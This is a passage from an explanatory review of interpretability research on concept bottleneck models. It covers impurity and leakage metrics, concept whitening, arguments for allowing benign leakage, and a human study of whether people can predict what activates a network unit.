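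Leaving out a needed concept makes leakage worse. In the artificial task described earlier, where the true values of two of the three features allow 75% accuracy, a jointly trained bottleneck with units for those two features exceeded 90% accuracy. Either unit could predict the missing feature with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a pure unit. Adding an unlabelled third unit didn't fix this. Across repeated runs, its AUC for the missing feature was 0.4 ± 0.4, and the two labelled units still carried information about that feature.

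Mahinpei and colleagues' test of concept whitening, described earlier, is harder to interpret, because the separate network that recovered the concepts received an axis's entire feature map, while the final layer of the whitened network received only one average per map. The final layer therefore could not have used everything the separate network found. The final layer's weights are more direct evidence of a problem, because they were 0.87 for the axis aligned with the digit 1 and 0.06 for the one aligned with the digit 2, although both digits mattered equally for the task.

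### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, developed two measures of what units contain beyond their own concepts. For the oracle impurity score, they train a small network for every pair of unit i and concept j to predict the true value of j from i. They then do the same using the true value of concept i in place of the unit. With k concepts, the score is

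(2/k) × √(sum over all pairs of (AUC from unit i − AUC from true concept i)²).

Suppose there are two independent concepts, and each unit predicts its own concept perfectly and the other with an AUC of 0.7. The true value of one concept predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. Two of the four differences are then 0.2 and the others are 0, which gives a score of √0.08, or 0.28. The score compares units with true labels, so it doesn't penalise a perfect "sky" unit for predicting airplanes better than chance.

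The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread over several units. For each concept, it sets aside the most correlated units and tests how well the remaining ones predict the concept. It then averages the result over different correlation cut-offs. A score of 0.5 means the remaining units carry no information about the concept, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

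To test these measures, the team built two sets of artificial scores for five concepts. In the pure set, a concept that was present got a random score between 0.95 and 1. In the impure set, the score's exact position within that range also encoded the values of the other four concepts. Rounding would make the two sets identical. The oracle score rose from 0.05 for the pure set to 0.23 for the impure one, and the niche score rose from 0.66 to 0.72. Three of four existing measures of disentanglement showed no difference, and the fourth changed by less than half a percentage point.

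The team then tested several kinds of model on artificial data:

| Model | Training labels | Impurity of single units | Impurity across sets of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with probabilities | Concepts and answers | Lowest | Lowest |
| Concept whitening | Concepts and answers | At least as high as in models without concept labels | Lower than in autoencoders |
| Two methods that discover concepts | Answers only | Higher than in some autoencoders | Differed between the two methods |
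| Autoencoders | None, or weak hints about the concepts | Sometimes lower without hints | Lower with hints |

The result for concept whitening is surprising because its training uses labelled examples of every concept. Correlation between the concepts can't fully explain it, since the methods ranked the same when the concepts were independent. Whitening scored even worse when the test used entire feature maps instead of one number per map. Bottleneck models also became less pure when their concept scores weren't limited to values between 0 and 1.

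Another experiment shows why impurity matters. The team gave 75% of the training images a background colour that matched their class, then tested the model on images without these colours. The model still recognised the concepts accurately but often predicted the wrong class, even though the concepts fully determined the right one. Both impurity scores were higher than for a model trained on the original images, which is consistent with the concept units containing information about the background colour.

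*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the scores failed to distinguish models whose concept predictions depended heavily on the wrong part of an image from models whose predictions depended on it only slightly. The scores compare predictions with labels, so they can't show which pixels led to a prediction. Parisini and colleagues found that the oracle score was well above zero even for yes-or-no bottlenecks and varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model.

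### Leakage about the answer

The oracle score also measures only what a unit reveals about other concepts. In the example of cats and dogs, the fur unit leaks the answer itself. Parisini and colleagues measure this with a concepts-task leakage score,

max(0, (I(unit, answer) − I(true concept, answer)) / H(answer)),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. The fur score determines the answer completely, while the true value of "fur" reveals nothing about it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A similar score compares how much two units reveal about each other with how much their true concepts do.

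The team tested these scores against interventions, in which a person replaces predicted concept values with the true ones. If the later layers rely on leaked information, replacing the predicted values removes it and accuracy can fall. Both models in one pair predicted every concept and every answer correctly, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have distinguished them. With the true concept values, one remained perfectly accurate, while the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below the best accuracy those values allowed.

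Across eight datasets or dataset versions, the concepts-task score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost in this way, and always did better than the oracle score. The score for leakage between concepts did slightly worse than the oracle score in three of the eight cases, so the claim that both new scores consistently outperform the oracle score is too strong.

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage increased when training put little weight on the concepts, when units could take a wider range of values than the labels, and when important concepts were missing. In seven of nine cases, it also increased when the final layer was linear but the true relationship wasn't. Designers often choose a linear final layer because its weights are easy to read. If that layer is too simple for the task, training can move the missing complexity into the concept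 units, which makes them harder to read.

Other measures use the same basic comparison. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains linear classifiers on the true concepts and on the predicted ones. If the predicted concepts give better results, it counts the difference as leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure based on information theory. The paper tests it mainly on synthetic data and finds that the choice of classifier affects its stability.

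A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, from one run of each. The fourth design scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept units may be pure but don't explain its answers.

As a remedy, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding a component to predict each unit's value from the true value of its concept alone. The fur unit would do badly on this test, because knowing that an animal has fur isn't enough to tell whether the unit's score is 0.6 or 0.9.

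### Leaving room for unnamed information

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves the information about each named concept in a known place, where a person can correct it.

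He tested this on bird photographs with only 22 of the usual concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A version with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and recognised the named concepts almost as well. An extra loss trained the later layers to use the named units by penalising errors in the answer when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species belonged to the same concepts in both models, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss.

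The 500 unlabelled units together must decide many of the answers, since accuracy rose by almost 26 percentage points. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show this combined contribution. A model without leakage uses only the named concepts, so they account for all its answers, including the wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga is therefore not quite right to reply that incomplete concepts can't fully explain even such a model's predictions. His stronger argument is that a partial explanation of an accurate model may be more useful in practice than a complete explanation of one that is wrong more than half the time.

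The 500 units also differ from the fur unit, which carries extra information under a misleading label. If the extra information sits in separate, unnamed units, a reader at least knows that something is missing.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

None of these scores involves a person looking at a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

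The study covered 767 units from nine image networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the reference images were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for all the networks. Synthetic images generated to activate the unit helped less. Newer, larger or more accurate networks weren't easier to understand, and two of the most recent designs did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison.

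The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which one new photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least. The team repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance fell sharply, and it was close to chance with synthetic reference images. People could therefore recognise what activated a unit most, but had a limited grasp of its overall behaviour.

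Researchers sometimes label a unit by looking at the images that activate it most, as with the unlabelled axes in concept whitening. A label such as "lesion borders" may describe the images with the highest values on an axis but be a poor guide to the moderate values that most images produce.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between how easy a unit was to understand and how concentrated its patches of activation were, or how many images it responded to. The part-based filter loss of Zhang and colleagues makes activations more concentrated, so it's unclear whether the loss makes filters easier for people to understand. But Zimmermann and colleagues compared units that varied naturally in ordinary networks, and training every filter to respond to one part could have a different effect.

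Zimmermann and colleagues don't describe any of the nine networks as trained with a disentangling loss. One was trained to resist adversarial attacks, which made synthetic images more helpful, but still less so than photographs. The study therefore supports the case for training networks specifically to be readable, but doesn't show that the existing losses achieve this. A direct test would give people the same task with filters from two versions of VGG-16, one trained with the filter loss and one without.

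A person might know exactly what a unit detects, and so be able to predict its response, but still be unable to tell whether the network's diagnosis is right. Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish their work from studies such as *HIVE* (2022), which test how useful explanations of individual decisions are to people.

The experiments on monotone models by Sill, Liu and colleagues, Chen and Ye, and Koklev measured predictive performance or compliance with the constraint. They did not test what loan officers or other readers could do with the models, and Nguyen's call for user studies of his constrained networks still applies to these designs. If two applicants differ only in income, anyone who knows the constraint can say that the one with the higher income won't get a lower score. To show whether people understand the rest of the model, a study would have to ask questions that the constraint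 alone can't answer, such as whether an applicant with a higher income scores above one with more savings.

### Debugging with impure units

Mahinpei and colleagues argue that leakage can be a useful signal. If concept scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values do, the concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse. In their example, a shop sells only its acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of each fruit sells, so "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" are useless as yes-or-no concepts. An expert who investigated why the scores worked better could replace these concepts with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

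This kind of debugging works with impure units because the developer can check each suspected fault against labelled data. For example, if a unit mostly detects birds' wings but also responds to the sky, the developer can test photographs with other backgrounds. Impure units can also support user corrections, provided that tests with true concept values show that accuracy improves.

The argument doesn't extend to using a concept score to explain a particular decision, or to prove that a model ignores some other feature. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the model's concepts, so training may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated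 to the grade.
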